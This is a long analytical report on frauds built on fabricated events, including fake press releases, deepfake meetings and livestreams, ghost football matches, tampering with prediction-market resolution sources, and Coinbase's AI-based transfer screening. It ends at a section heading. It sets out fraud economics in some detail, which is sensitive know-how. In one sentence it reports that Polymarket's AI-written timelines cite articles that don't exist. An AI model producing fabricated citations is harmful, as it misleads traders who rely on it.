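Jakob pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. In the SEC's separate civil case, a court ordered him to give up about $353,000, which covered his profit, the losses he had avoided and interest, and to pay a penalty of $102,642, about 43% of his profit. At that rate, the fraudster in the example would return the $100,000 and pay another $43,000 if caught. With no other punishment, the fraud would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 70%. Deterrence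 therefore has to come mostly from the threat of prison.

### Checks by newswires and exchanges

In the Vinci case, the authorities punished only Bloomberg for spreading the news. The AMF fined it €5 million in December 2019 for publishing information that it should have known was false. Its journalists had checked nothing, although the release contained several errors, arrived during trading hours and was bound to lower the share price. The regulator held that the allowances for journalism in European market abuse rules protect only reporters who act in good faith to provide accurate information.

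The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that the AMF had recognised Bloomberg's good faith, that other reputable outlets had repeated the story, and that Bloomberg was the first to expose it. A Paris appeal court cut the fine to €3 million in 2021. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2024), upheld the reduced fine as a proportionate restriction on free expression.

Bloomberg's quick denial helped the price recover, but it came too late for anyone who sold in the first five minutes. A check before publication would have protected them. The journalists published within about a minute because subscribers pay for speed, and if an agency stops to check, a rival may publish first. A fine gives every agency a reason to accept the delay.

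After the hoax, the AMF encouraged news agencies to examine the domain name and wording of the sender's email address, look for any certification of the company's email, and compare the release with what the company's authorised distributor had sent out. It planned to publish a list of those distributors so that journalists would know where to look. It also advised companies to send every release to their distributor and the news agencies at the same time, preferably outside trading hours, to watch for imitations of their web addresses, and to keep a standard denial ready.

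Voice cloning would make it less safe to check a release by ringing the telephone number on it, because a reporter could now hear a good imitation of the company's spokesperson or chief executive. But a cloned voice can't put a false release into an authorised distributor's records. The hoaxer would still have to get past the distributor's checks, as Jakob did at Internet Wire, so the regulator also examined the distributors' security.

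If a fake announcement gets past every other check, the exchange can still halt trading. Nasdaq halted Emulex 59 minutes after the release and 16 minutes after the first headline, because the company told it the news was false. Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, automatically halted trading in any share in the main French index that moved by 10%. An automatic halt is faster because nobody has to work out whether the news is true. Euronext halted Vinci three times, twice as the share price fell and once as it rose after the denial.

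Vinci's share price fell again after the first trading halt. Two successive falls of 10% compound to 19%, close to the 18.28% that the shares lost. The AMF asked Euronext to review the 10% threshold so that halts would begin sooner, and to set a minimum length for them that would give people time to assess the news. If the first halt had lasted until Bloomberg's denial, the shares would have lost little more than 10%.

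## What the loss figures show

Arup's loss is known, but nobody can say how much fabricated events cost in total, because the main official counts of fraud don't separate them from other deceptions. The closest official figure is the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI.

In 2025, the public sent 1,008,597 complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI unit that collects reports of online crime, with losses totaling $20.877 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of those complaints "AI Related". They account for $893 million, or 4.3% of the total. The FBI didn't use the label in earlier years, so there are no earlier figures to compare.

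The table compares AI-labeled complaints with all complaints of the same type. Business email compromise is fraud in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, so the Arup case would belong in that category.

| Crime type | All losses | Losses labelled AI | AI share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
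| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

AI-labelled complaints involve about twice the average loss, but most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it does not by itself show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-labelled losses, and it causes large losses with or without AI. Among the four crime types compared, AI-labelled complaints have larger average losses in two and smaller ones in the other two. The gap is widest for business email compromise, but that average rests on only 135 complaints.

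### What the AI label means

The FBI defines its AI label as "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." IC3 analysts review complaints as appropriate and add such labels, but the AI label depends on what the victim wrote.

The AI-labelled total misses losses from victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI says this is why AI accounts for so little of investment fraud. If AI had played a part in half of investment fraud losses, the true figure would be almost seven times the labelled one. But the 93% of losses without the label don't show that victims overlooked AI, since the share could be the same if most of the scammers hadn't used any.

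The label can also overstate AI's role. A complaint about a bogus trading program advertised as "AI-powered" contains a reference to AI even if the program was an empty web page, and so does a complaint from someone who guesses that a caller's voice was cloned. The whole loss counts even if AI was used only to polish one email. The FBI doesn't estimate the size of either error.

The tables are also inconsistent with one another. The AI complaints listed by crime type add up to 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints (60%) and $799 million of the $893 million in losses. The number of complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency is 7,623 in one place and 8,712 in another. These differences don't change the general picture, but they make 4.3% a rough figure.

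The FBI has no separate crime type for fabricated events. Losses to a fake Musk giveaway might fall under investment fraud, or under advance fee fraud, which covers people who pay in the hope of receiving something worth more. The advance fee category has only $1.6 million of AI-labelled losses. A fake meeting would count as business email compromise, whose definition mentions virtual meeting applications. If a bookmaker reported paying out on a ghost game, the loss would probably go under "Other".

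The closest thing to a separate figure is for invented family emergencies, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, sometimes with a voice clone. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these in 2025. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) also describes fake kidnappings, in which criminals send AI-generated images and videos of a victim's loved one and demand a ransom. These events are entirely fabricated, but INTERPOL doesn't give a total for them.

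### What other official bodies count

INTERPOL's headline figure for 2025, $442 billion in worldwide losses to financial fraud, is about 21 times the FBI's total. It covers fraud of every kind and comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit group that published it with a fraud-detection company. INTERPOL itself helped its members with more than 1,500 international fraud cases in 2024 and 2025, involving $1.1 billion. It also reports a 54% rise in its fraud-related alerts, which measure how often police forces asked one another for help.

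The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, according to Tabla, a Singapore newspaper. That estimate covers East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). The office's estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion for East and Southeast Asia alone (JURIST, 2024, *UNODC report reveals Asian crime syndicates exploit advanced tech*). The extra countries can't explain most of the rise, because the roughly 33 million people in Australia and New Zealand would have had to lose over $1,500 each to account for all of it. Most of the 2025 losses came from investment fraud, and neither account gives the share that involved AI.

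Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime. Its chapter on online fraud gives no monetary figure for fraud that uses AI, but it describes fraudsters using AI to personalise messages, write call-centre scripts, impersonate bank staff and police, and run voice bots that identify likely victims before a person takes over.

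National figures mostly count what victims report. INTERPOL cites losses of roughly $3.5 billion in Britain and $721 million in Singapore, where the total fell in 2025. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, recorded $7.9 billion in investment scam losses for 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI's figure is close, at $8.6 billion, but the two can't be added because the same victim can complain to both agencies.

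Only one widely repeated figure is presented as a measure of what AI adds to fraud. An INTERPOL press release (2026) said that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. The figure comes from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and it compares revenue without subtracting costs. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that scam operations with links to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the rest. They also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. If both groups ran for equally long, the AI-linked operations received about nine times as many transfers, but the average transfer was about half as large.

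The comparison also does not show that AI caused the difference. Chainalysis worked from known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Large operations can afford more tools of every sort, and a scammer who used a free chatbot, or paid for one by card, would fall into the "traditional" group. JURIST also cites the UN office for a 600% rise in deepfake content linked to crime in Southeast Asia, but that figure counts content and does not show whether anyone paid.

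### How strong the evidence is

This kind of fraud has no official category, so the individual cases are the best guide. The table sorts them by what has been shown about each.

| Strength of evidence | Made with AI | Made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money documented as stolen | Musk stream of 2024, $50,537; Arup meeting, $25.6 million | *Saturday Night Live* streams, over $9 million; Emulex press release, $241,000; Molipur league, about $3,800 |
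| Theft alleged or reported, not proved | US indictment, about $129 million; Fideuram, €95 million | Azov Cup, up to £100,000 in bets |
| Audience deceived, no loss shown | Flying-car stream, $4.7 million blocked; Nvidia keynote; World Cup ceremony | Video games shown as 2022 World Cup matches |
| Technically possible, no case among those above | A whole generated match offered for betting; an AI-made company announcement used to trade shares | |

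The sums in the AI column that fraudsters took or allegedly took total about $263 million over roughly three years and across several countries. That equals 1.3% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 alone. Nearly all of it came from companies. A strict count of fabricated events would exclude the Fideuram fraud, which had no staged meeting, and reduce the total to about $155 million. Documented losses from fakes aimed at the public total $50,537.

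The bottom row is the least certain, because a bookmaker that paid out on an AI-generated match might never notice, and one that did would have little reason to disclose it.

### Cases that nobody reports

The small totals may mean that most cases go unseen. The best evidence for this comes from an FBI operation that finds and warns people who are losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 victims, and 78% didn't know they were being scammed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. People who don't know about the fraud can't report it or say whether it involved AI. INTERPOL says shame and fear of blame keep many victims silent after they find out.

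The New York indictment also suggests that reported losses are too low. It alleges that one group took $129 million, or $43 million a year if the total was spread evenly. All the complaints of AI-assisted business email compromise that the FBI received in 2025 added up to $30 million. The comparison is rough, because some of the group's victims were foreign and the yearly split is a guess, but the FBI total probably leaves out a large share of losses.

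Under-reporting affects every kind of fraud, so it can only explain why fabricated events look rare if their victims stay silent more often than other victims do. That is plausible for a company whose finance department obeyed a fake director, since publicity would embarrass it. It is much less plausible for livestreams, because they are public and collect money in wallets that anyone can inspect. Bitdefender counted about 9,000 malicious YouTube streams in 2024. If each earned the $930 average that Liu and colleagues found, together they took $8.4 million. Counting every payment to the same wallets, whatever its timing, would raise this to about $20 million, or a tenth of one percent of the losses reported to the FBI. The average comes from 2023 and early 2024. A few streams on the scale of the flying car would raise the total considerably, but livestreams would still be a small part of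 online fraud.

### Simpler frauds that take more

Fabricated events may also be rare because fraudsters do better without them. The largest item in the FBI's figures is cryptocurrency investment fraud, with 61,559 complaints and $7.2 billion in losses, or about $117,000 per complaint. The scammers start with a text message or a dating profile, spend weeks building trust, and move the victim to a fake trading site that shows invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees. By comparison, the average payer to a giveaway stream lost about $4,800. People with large losses are more likely to complain, so the real gap is smaller than these averages suggest. The gap exists because a stream usually gets one payment from a stranger, while a scammer who stays in touch can ask again.

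Some of the costliest frauds need hardly any technology. In about 725 complaints, criminals posing as officials or technical support staff sent couriers to collect cash or gold from victims. Losses averaged $430,000 and totalled $311.8 million, more than ten times the AI-labelled losses from business email compromise.

Europol's description of the trade fits this too. The tools it presents as essential are phishing messages, malicious advertisements, false caller numbers and SIM boxes, which hold hundreds of SIM cards and let criminals register accounts and send messages in bulk. A network that police broke up in October 2025 ran 1,200 of these boxes with 40,000 SIM cards, and its customers had used them to open more than 49 million online accounts. These tools find victims and hide the caller, and none of them requires a staged event.

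Large totals don't prove that long conversations are more profitable, because they take so much labour. INTERPOL estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in scam centres, many of them trafficked and forced to defraud others. Chatbots can cut this labour cost, and the FBI reports that investment scammers already use AI to run thousands of conversations at once, each worded differently. As the most lucrative fraud becomes cheaper to run, scammers have less reason to invent a keynote or a football match. Inventing an event makes more sense when the target, such as a bookmaker, pays out on a result without needing to be persuaded.

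## How betting operators and prediction markets can be deceived

Bookmakers settle bets on minor matches using their suppliers' data, and prediction markets settle contracts using their resolution sources, so a fraudster can cheat either one with false information that the public never sees.

### From the fixture list to the payout

Suppose a licensed bookmaker takes bets on a friendly between two minor clubs and gets the fixture from a data company. A fraudster can plant a false fixture with a plausible web page, email or scout, as in the earlier ghost games. Fake video adds little, because the match hasn't started. A white paper on ghost games by Sportradar, one of the largest sports data companies, advises data firms to confirm every fixture with the sport's governing body, according to SBC News' *Sportradar*. This check catches even a perfect forgery, because the fraudster doesn't control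 the governing body's reply.

Once the match begins, the bookmaker needs live data, which a fake livestream can't supply. *FIFA+ livestreams fuel global in-play betting markets for illegal operators* (2025), an investigation by Play the Game, a Danish organisation that examines how sport is run, reports that streams typically lag about ten seconds behind play and often much longer. If bookmakers set odds from a stream, anyone at the ground could bet on a goal before the odds changed, which is why bookmakers rely on scouts. Ben Patterson, who has held senior integrity jobs at Sportradar and two of its competitors, told Play the Game that betting on such matches wouldn't be feasible without scouts.

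Fake video or sound could help deceive a data company that doubts its scout. Sportradar's white paper suggests recording background noise to confirm that the scout is at the match. Such noise is weak evidence by itself, since even the Molipur gang used crowd noise from the internet. A generated video stream might now also reassure someone who asks to see the game.

The bookmaker's software sets the odds from the reported score and the money staked, so a falsely reported goal changes the odds without anyone looking at images of the match. The bookmaker also limits how much each customer can stake, and usually sets lower limits on obscure matches because it knows less about the teams.

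Other software looks for strange betting. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* (2026) describes a system that tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers and customer accounts at hundreds of operators, with human analysts reviewing every alert. In one football match, the main odds stayed stable, but accounts that rarely bet on corners staked similar, unusually high amounts on a corner market within short periods. Realistic footage wouldn't hide this pattern, because the system examines the bets.

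After the final whistle, the bookmaker pays out on the reported score unless something has made it suspicious, in which case it can ask for proof or void the bets and return the stakes. Video would probably help a fraudster most at this stage. SBOBET paid out on the invented Slutsk match after seeing an email and a match report, and a short generated clip of the goals would have made the same story more convincing.

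### Betting against a bookmaker, or being one

Stake limits cap what a fraudster can win from a bookmaker. Suppose 40 accounts each stake £200 on the invented winner at decimal odds of 3.0, meaning a total return of £3 per pound staked. Each bet returns £600, a gain of £400, so together the accounts gain £16,000 on stakes of £8,000. The table shows how the bookmaker's response changes that gain.

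| What the bookmaker does | Fraudster's gain |
|---|---|
| Pays all 40 bets at 3.0 | £16,000 |
| Cuts the odds to 2.0 after the first 20 bets | £12,000 |
| Limits each account to £50 | £4,000 |
| Voids every bet and returns the stakes | £0 |

Voiding the bets doesn't punish the fraudster, who loses only the cost of the attempt. If that cost is a £600 bribe to the scout, the top of the usual range, the fraud breaks even when the bookmaker pays out one time in 27. The 40 accounts also cost something, since the fraudster must open them in other people's names. But if four rival bookmakers copied the fixture with the same limits, the possible gain would rise to £80,000.

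Generated footage doesn't change these sums unless it makes a bookmaker less likely to void the bets. The work is getting the fixture listed and keeping the data consistent. Oscar Brodkin, the Sportradar investigator who wrote the white paper, thought this made ghost games harder than ordinary match-fixing, while Marsh thought they were cheaper and safer. Both may be right, because a ghost game takes more planning but requires no bribes to players.

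A fraudster who owns the betting site faces no stake limits, scouts or outside monitoring. If the money splits 60 to 40 at even odds, as in the Molipur example, and the less popular team wins, the site keeps a fifth of the stakes, or £2,000 when 1,000 customers bet £10 each. At the pace planned in Molipur, the site would earn the same £16,000 from eight such matches in less than three days, and it can keep going for as long as customers return. It can also refuse to pay the winners.

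Convincing video helps this fraudster directly because the victims are the customers, who decide from what they see whether to bet, how much, and whether to come back.

### Why bookmakers list matches they can't check

Obscure fixtures give customers something to bet on at any hour. In a nine-month investigation, four journalists found close to a thousand semi-professional and youth games on betting markets every weekend, according to Play the Game's *Investigative data project exposes dubious actions in betting industry* (2022). Data companies collected live data on English football down to the eighth level.

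The risk of a ghost game does little to discourage bookmakers from listing matches. If each of RunningBall's two known bad fixtures had cost a bookmaker £16,000, the average loss across the 156,000 matches it covered would have been about 21 pence. Even if 50 times as many had gone unnoticed, the average would have been about £10. A bookmaker that expects to earn more than that from a match has a reason to list it.

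Payouts, reputation and licence conditions give betting operators reasons to keep out fake matches. Brodkin warned that a ghost game can damage the club, the federation, the bookmaker and the data provider, and that a league might lose sponsors through no fault of its own. But the data companies sell the data that makes betting on minor matches possible while also selling sports bodies protection against corruption. Nick Raudenski, a former head of integrity at FIFA and UEFA, called them "data wolves in sheep's integrity clothing". Sportradar told Play the Game that it couldn't detect suspicious matches without its data business, and that the business depends on clean sport.

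Sportradar's point about detection is fair, since its monitoring uses the betting data that the business supplies. But that point doesn't address Patterson's complaint that selling live data from low-level matches increases the threat. Sportradar also earns money from the fixtures it would have to drop if it couldn't check them.

### What the monitors find

Sportradar detected 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before. It reports a rate of one match in 709, down from one in 608. That rate implies about 790,000 matches, but Sportradar's *Sports integrity strengthens as global match-fixing declines in 2025* (2026) counts more than a million monitored events, so the two figures evidently use different bases. Football accounted for 618 of the suspicious matches. Cricket cases rose from 16 to 59, two thirds of them in smaller competitions, and Sportradar attributes the increase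 partly to its improved detection.

The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which has more than 90 betting companies as members, counts differently. Its *2025 Sports Betting Integrity Report* lists 300 suspicious alerts for the year. That was the most since 2020, and IBIA's data helped confirm that 54 matches had been manipulated, according to Focus Gaming News' *IBIA report shows rise in suspicious betting alerts*. IBIA reported another 70 alerts in its *Q1 Integrity Report 2026* (2026) and 76 in its *Q2 Integrity Report 2026* (2026), 25 of them in football and 16 in esports. At that pace, the 2026 total will be close to that of 2025.

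IBIA's members monitor more than 1.5 million events a year, so 300 alerts is about one per 5,000 events, a seventh of Sportradar's rate. The gap probably reflects differences in what each organisation can see and how sure it wants to be before it raises an alert. Neither total separates ghost games from fixed matches, and a ghost game is counted only if the betting on it looks suspicious.

Licence rules on monitoring vary by jurisdiction. IBIA lists the Netherlands, Germany, Brazil, 32 American states and the Canadian provinces of Ontario and Alberta as places where its service is licensed, approved or meets the regulator's requirements. More than 50 licensed operators use Sportradar to meet similar obligations. In Malta, where many online bookmakers hold licences, the regulator itself circulates alerts. It shared 49 in the third quarter of 2025, according to iGaming Capital's *Football and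 tennis dominate suspicious betting cases, MGA Q3 2025 report shows*. Thirteen led to reports for sports governing bodies, nine had reports in progress, and 27 needed no report.

The Maltese regulator concluded in October 2026 that a small number of reports of suspicious bets can reflect tight risk controls, because restrictive limits make a bookmaker less useful to a match-fixer (*MGA Review*, 2026). It also found gaps in how operators monitor bets and escalate concerns. These reporting duties begin with a suspicious bet, whereas a call to the governing body would catch an invented match before anyone had bet on it.

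### Operators without a licence

An unlicensed bookmaker, meaning one with no licence in the country where its customers live, can ignore all of this. The journalists in Play the Game's 2022 account found that such operators don't report suspicious betting, since no licence condition requires it. To see which data companies would supply one, the journalists invented a bookmaker called Fanzone.bet that specialised in the lowest-level matches available, and asked for a feed. More than ten well-known firms responded, and only two asked about a licence. One took the journalists' word for it, and the other asked for proof but was willing to supply data without seeing any.

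The same investigation reported that 1xBet stages and streams sports such as indoor football and ice hockey, using "players" hired to resemble real clubs and teams. If customers believe that the real teams are playing, these are fake matches. The finding is consistent with what Misha, the organiser behind Molipur, told Sports Illustrated about working for 1xBet, but doesn't confirm it. Play the Game doesn't accuse 1xBet of choosing the results. An operator that did choose them would need no outside help, because it would control the players, the video, the data and the payouts.

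Unlicensed operators also use genuine matches that almost nobody follows. Over two weeks in late 2025, Play the Game found more than 100 low-level matches that were streamed on FIFA+, FIFA's free streaming service, and open to betting during play. Companies offered bets on most of them in places where they had no licence. 1xBet showed FIFA+ streams of club matches from Aruba and the Seychelles beside its odds. Neither country's federation knew that anyone could bet on its matches.

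Those matches are real, but they get customers used to blurry pictures of clubs they have never heard of. A staged or generated match would look ordinary on the same page. The federation might be the only body able to confirm that it never took place, and the Seychelles federation told Play the Game that it "did not have a clue" about the betting on its real matches.

Pirate streams bring these operators customers. InsiderSport's *Inside the UK's illegal streaming problem* reports a campaign group's estimate of 3.6 billion illegal sports streams in Britain in a year, double the number in 2022. It says 89% of them carried advertisements for black-market bookmakers, whose share of an £8.2 billion market had grown in three years from 2% to 9%, or about £740 million. The stream count is hard to reconcile with a separate survey, which estimated that almost four million people in Britain used an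 illegal source for live sport in 2023, because that would mean about 900 streams each. The count may include every reconnection, or the survey may have missed many viewers. The 89% figure is more informative because it shows who pays for the piracy.

In India, the operators of a large illegal betting network could keep bettors' money. CloudSEK, a cybersecurity company, gained access to an administrator's panel that controlled more than 25 betting sites during the 2026 Indian Premier League season. Between May 2025 and May 2026, the network's agents refused more than 9,300 withdrawal requests worth about 46.5 million rupees (4.65 crore). The requests averaged 5,000 rupees, or about $55, but some were as high as 500,000 rupees.

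The OECD's database entry attributed this sum to all 1,200 or more web domains that promoted illegal betting. CloudSEK's own account shows that it came from one panel, so losses across the whole trade were probably much larger. The panel's figure could be too high, because a customer who asked for the same money three times may be counted three times, or too low, because it leaves out customers who lost every bet and never asked for money.

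The cricket matches were real, but the sites misled customers into believing they could withdraw their money. The sites let new customers win small sums, which encouraged larger deposits. Operators could buy a ready-made copy of a betting site and have it running within days. Self-described prediction experts recruited customers on Telegram, Instagram and YouTube for a share of the deposits, sometimes using deepfakes of the cricketer Smriti Mandhana.

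### How a prediction market decides what happened

A prediction market contract usually pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 65 cents implies roughly a 65% chance. The best-known exchanges are Kalshi, which a US federal regulator supervises, and Polymarket. Polymarket has an American app that verifies users' identities and a more popular overseas platform where people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency.

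Each contract's written rules name its resolution source. Many of Polymarket's contracts on the war in Ukraine used the interactive map of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* reports that if the map became unavailable, a map by the Ukrainian project DeepState would replace it, followed by a "consensus of credible reporting". Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) reports that by mid-November 2025, almost $100 million was staked on nearly 100 such contracts.

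A bookmaker that pays out on a false result loses its own money, but on a prediction market the money comes from the traders who took the other side, and the exchange loses only some of their trust. The source whose reports settle the contracts usually earns nothing from them and may not want that role. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) said it strongly disapproved of betting on its maps and had not consented to it.

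#### The map of Myrnohrad

A Polymarket contract let people bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by 15 November 2025. According to the rule reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer would be yes if the Institute for the Study of War's map showed any part of a particular intersection in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time that day, even if Russia later lost control of it.

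Somebody at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) coloured an intersection red on its map of the Ukraine war, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there. Polymarket paid out to traders who had bet on a Russian capture, and by the next morning the red had been removed. Traders had put $1.3 million into the contract, and a few who had bet on the capture stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. A return that size means paying about 0.3 cents for a contract that then pays a dollar.

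The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) calls the edit to its Ukraine map "unauthorized and unapproved" and dates it to the night of 15 to 16 November. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, the first report of the edit, puts it before 10:48 UTC on the 15th, early morning in Washington. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its list of map-makers. An unnamed source said ISW had fired him, but ISW didn't confirm this. Responsible Statecraft offers no evidence that he had bet on the contract or taken money from anyone who had.

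The rule made a false edit unusually valuable because it depended on one map at one moment, any patch of red was enough, and later corrections did not count. ISW now marks its map while staff are editing it and again when the day's version is final. The Myrnohrad edit would not have affected a contract that settled only on final versions, or one that required two maps to agree. In an earlier dispute, over a railway in the city of Kupiansk, two rival maps showed no Russian advance where ISW's did.

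#### A thermometer and a reporter

In April 2026 a Polymarket trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris on the 15th would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The official sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport then recorded an abrupt spike, and the trader made $21,398. According to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), no other station in the area registered the jump, and the bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. People online speculated that someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering, but nobody has proved what caused the spike.

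Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, Le Bourget. The market is still vulnerable because its result depends on one thermometer. Averaging readings from several stations, or discarding any reading inconsistent with those from nearby stations, would force a cheat to tamper with several instruments at once.

Traders who can't alter a source may try to frighten the person behind it. Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes what happened after he reported in The Times of Israel that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran had struck Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile didn't count. Strangers wrote to Fabian asking him to change his report to say that debris from an interception had landed there. One then circulated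 a forged screenshot in which he appeared to agree. Another man offered one of Fabian's colleagues a share of his winnings to persuade Fabian to make the change.

The messages to Fabian became death threats, with details about his family and a claim that he was about to cost the sender's group $900,000. He refused to alter the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. The forged email was the same kind of supporting evidence that SBOBET accepted in 2015, but it failed because other users asked Fabian whether it was real.

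#### Moving the price instead

Fraudsters can also profit before a contract settles if a false story moves the price for long enough for them to sell. In August 2026 the firm Median Strategies published invented opinion polls, one of which put Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead, and Bass shared it. Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026) report in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* that the price of a Bass victory on Kalshi rose from about 63 to 65 cents within 15 minutes. On Polymarket, about 20 accounts bought thousands of contracts six minutes after the post, where a typical trade that week had been under $10. The American Prospect found a larger rise on Polymarket, from 61 cents the day before the poll to a peak of 70 shortly before the Los Angeles Times exposed it.

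Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old, created the firm. He called it a social experiment and said he had placed no bets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi found no trades by him on those races and that he doesn't appear to have a Polymarket account. The buyers may simply have believed the poll. Kalshi presented the episode as proof that its markets filter out false information, and pointed to a trader whose bet of over $1 million on another candidate in the mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds.

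That defence holds for busy markets, but most aren't busy. ACDC's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* classed 87% of the markets it examined as either low-volume, with under $10,000 wagered, or dominated by very few traders. A small sum can swing the price in such a market, though a fraudster would also struggle to find buyers afterwards.

The table compares what a $100 stake would have earned in these cases, assuming the trader could buy and sell at the prices given.

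| Case | Bought at | Sold or settled at | Gain on $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake poll, Kalshi | 63 cents | 65 cents | $3 |
| Fake poll, Polymarket at its peak | 61 cents | 70 cents | $15 |
| Paris temperature | about 0.6 cents | $1 | about $18,000 |
| Myrnohrad map | about 0.3 cents | $1 | up to $33,000 |

Corrupting the source that settles a contract pays over a thousand times better than moving the price, because it makes a nearly worthless contract worth a dollar. The total profit is still limited by how many contracts people will sell at a fraction of a cent. None of these schemes depended on generated video, and even a perfect deepfake of Russian troops in Myrnohrad would not have changed the map.

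Generated footage could matter more for contracts that settle on a "consensus of credible reporting", where a fake has to convince several newsrooms. Traders are easier to mislead than newsrooms, and Polymarket's own site already misleads them by accident. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) found that the site's AI-written news timelines misattribute reports and cite articles that don't exist.

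## Payment firms, video platforms and who bears the loss

On 15 October 2026, Tesla demonstrated its new "flying" Roadster at a SpaceX test site in Texas. Colliander reports in *Falsk Musk lovade dubbla pengarna* (2026) that scammers ran the fake flying-car stream, with its AI-made Elon Musk, at the same time. More than 500,000 people watched, according to *Consumer Protection Tuesday*, a Coinbase blog post published a month later.

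Coinbase blocked $4.7 million, about 91% of the money its customers tried to send, so the attempted transfers totaled about $5.2 million and nearly $0.5 million went through. Capstone Technologies Group's *Coinbase Blocks $4.7 Million in Transfers to Elon Musk Deepfake Scam* reports that the security news site BleepingComputer asked Coinbase how much had reached the scammers and had no answer by the time it published.

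If the "hundreds" of customers who tried to pay in those two hours numbered between 200 and 999, they tried to send an average of about $5,000 to $26,000 each and made up 0.04% to 0.2% of the audience. Even the lower share is ten times the payment rate Liu and colleagues found on older giveaway streams, and it counts the customers of only one exchange. Many of them were longtime Coinbase users. The stream was unusually persuasive, although the real event taking place at the same time may explain this as much as the deepfake does.

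### How Coinbase stopped the transfers

InternetUA's *ШІ-захист Coinbase заблокував переказ $4,7 млн шахраям із дипфейком Ілона Маска* (2026) describes Coinbase's three-part system. In the first part, machine-learning models score the risk of each outgoing transfer as the customer makes it. They look for links to giveaway schemes, imitation of well-known brands, and newly created wallets. Wallet age is useful because scammers can replace wallets faster than anyone can list them.

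The second part is an AI agent that starts a short conversation with any customer whose transfer looks risky. It explains how this kind of scam works and asks questions meant to make the customer doubt the offer. In the third part, the system estimates the reliability of each of the agent's messages before sending it, and can add safeguards if the estimate is low. This check matters because no employee was following the conversations, and a wrong message could reassure a victim or accuse an honest customer. Coinbase says it had never trained the agent on a giveaway tied to a product launch. The agent recognised the scam's general features, such as the promise to multiply money and the pressure to hurry.

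Scoring alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose customers make a million transfers, of which 100 go to scammers, and the models catch 91 of those but also flag one honest transfer in 200. They would flag about 5,000 honest transfers, or 55 for every scam they caught. Refusing all the flagged payments would drive customers away, whereas answering a few questions would take an honest customer a minute or two. During the Tesla stream, the proportion of victims among flagged customers was probably much higher, because hundreds of people were paying the same few wallets.

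The 91% doesn't count honest customers whom the system delayed. It is also the company's own figure, and CoinLab's *Coinbase says AI blocked $4.7M in deepfake Musk scam transfers* (2026) points out that it didn't come from an independent audit and can't predict how well the system will work against other scams. If customers tried again after the system stopped them, the total may count the same money twice. Some customers may also have paid from another exchange.

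The biggest gap is that Coinbase can block payments only from its own customers. In 2020, hackers hijacked 130 Twitter accounts, including those of Barack Obama, Bill Gates and Musk, and used them to collect bitcoin. The Block's *Coinbase says it prevented over 1,000 customers from sending $280,000* reports that only 14 Coinbase customers paid, about $3,000 in all, before the exchange blocked the hackers' addresses. The blocklist stopped about 99% of the money Coinbase customers tried to send, but the hackers still collected $121,000, nearly all of it from elsewhere. Without the block they might have collected $401,000, so one large exchange cut their takings by about 70%. The share of all payments blocked is the b that matters to a scammer in the profit formula, and nobody has published it for the Tesla stream.

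### What a payment firm can still check

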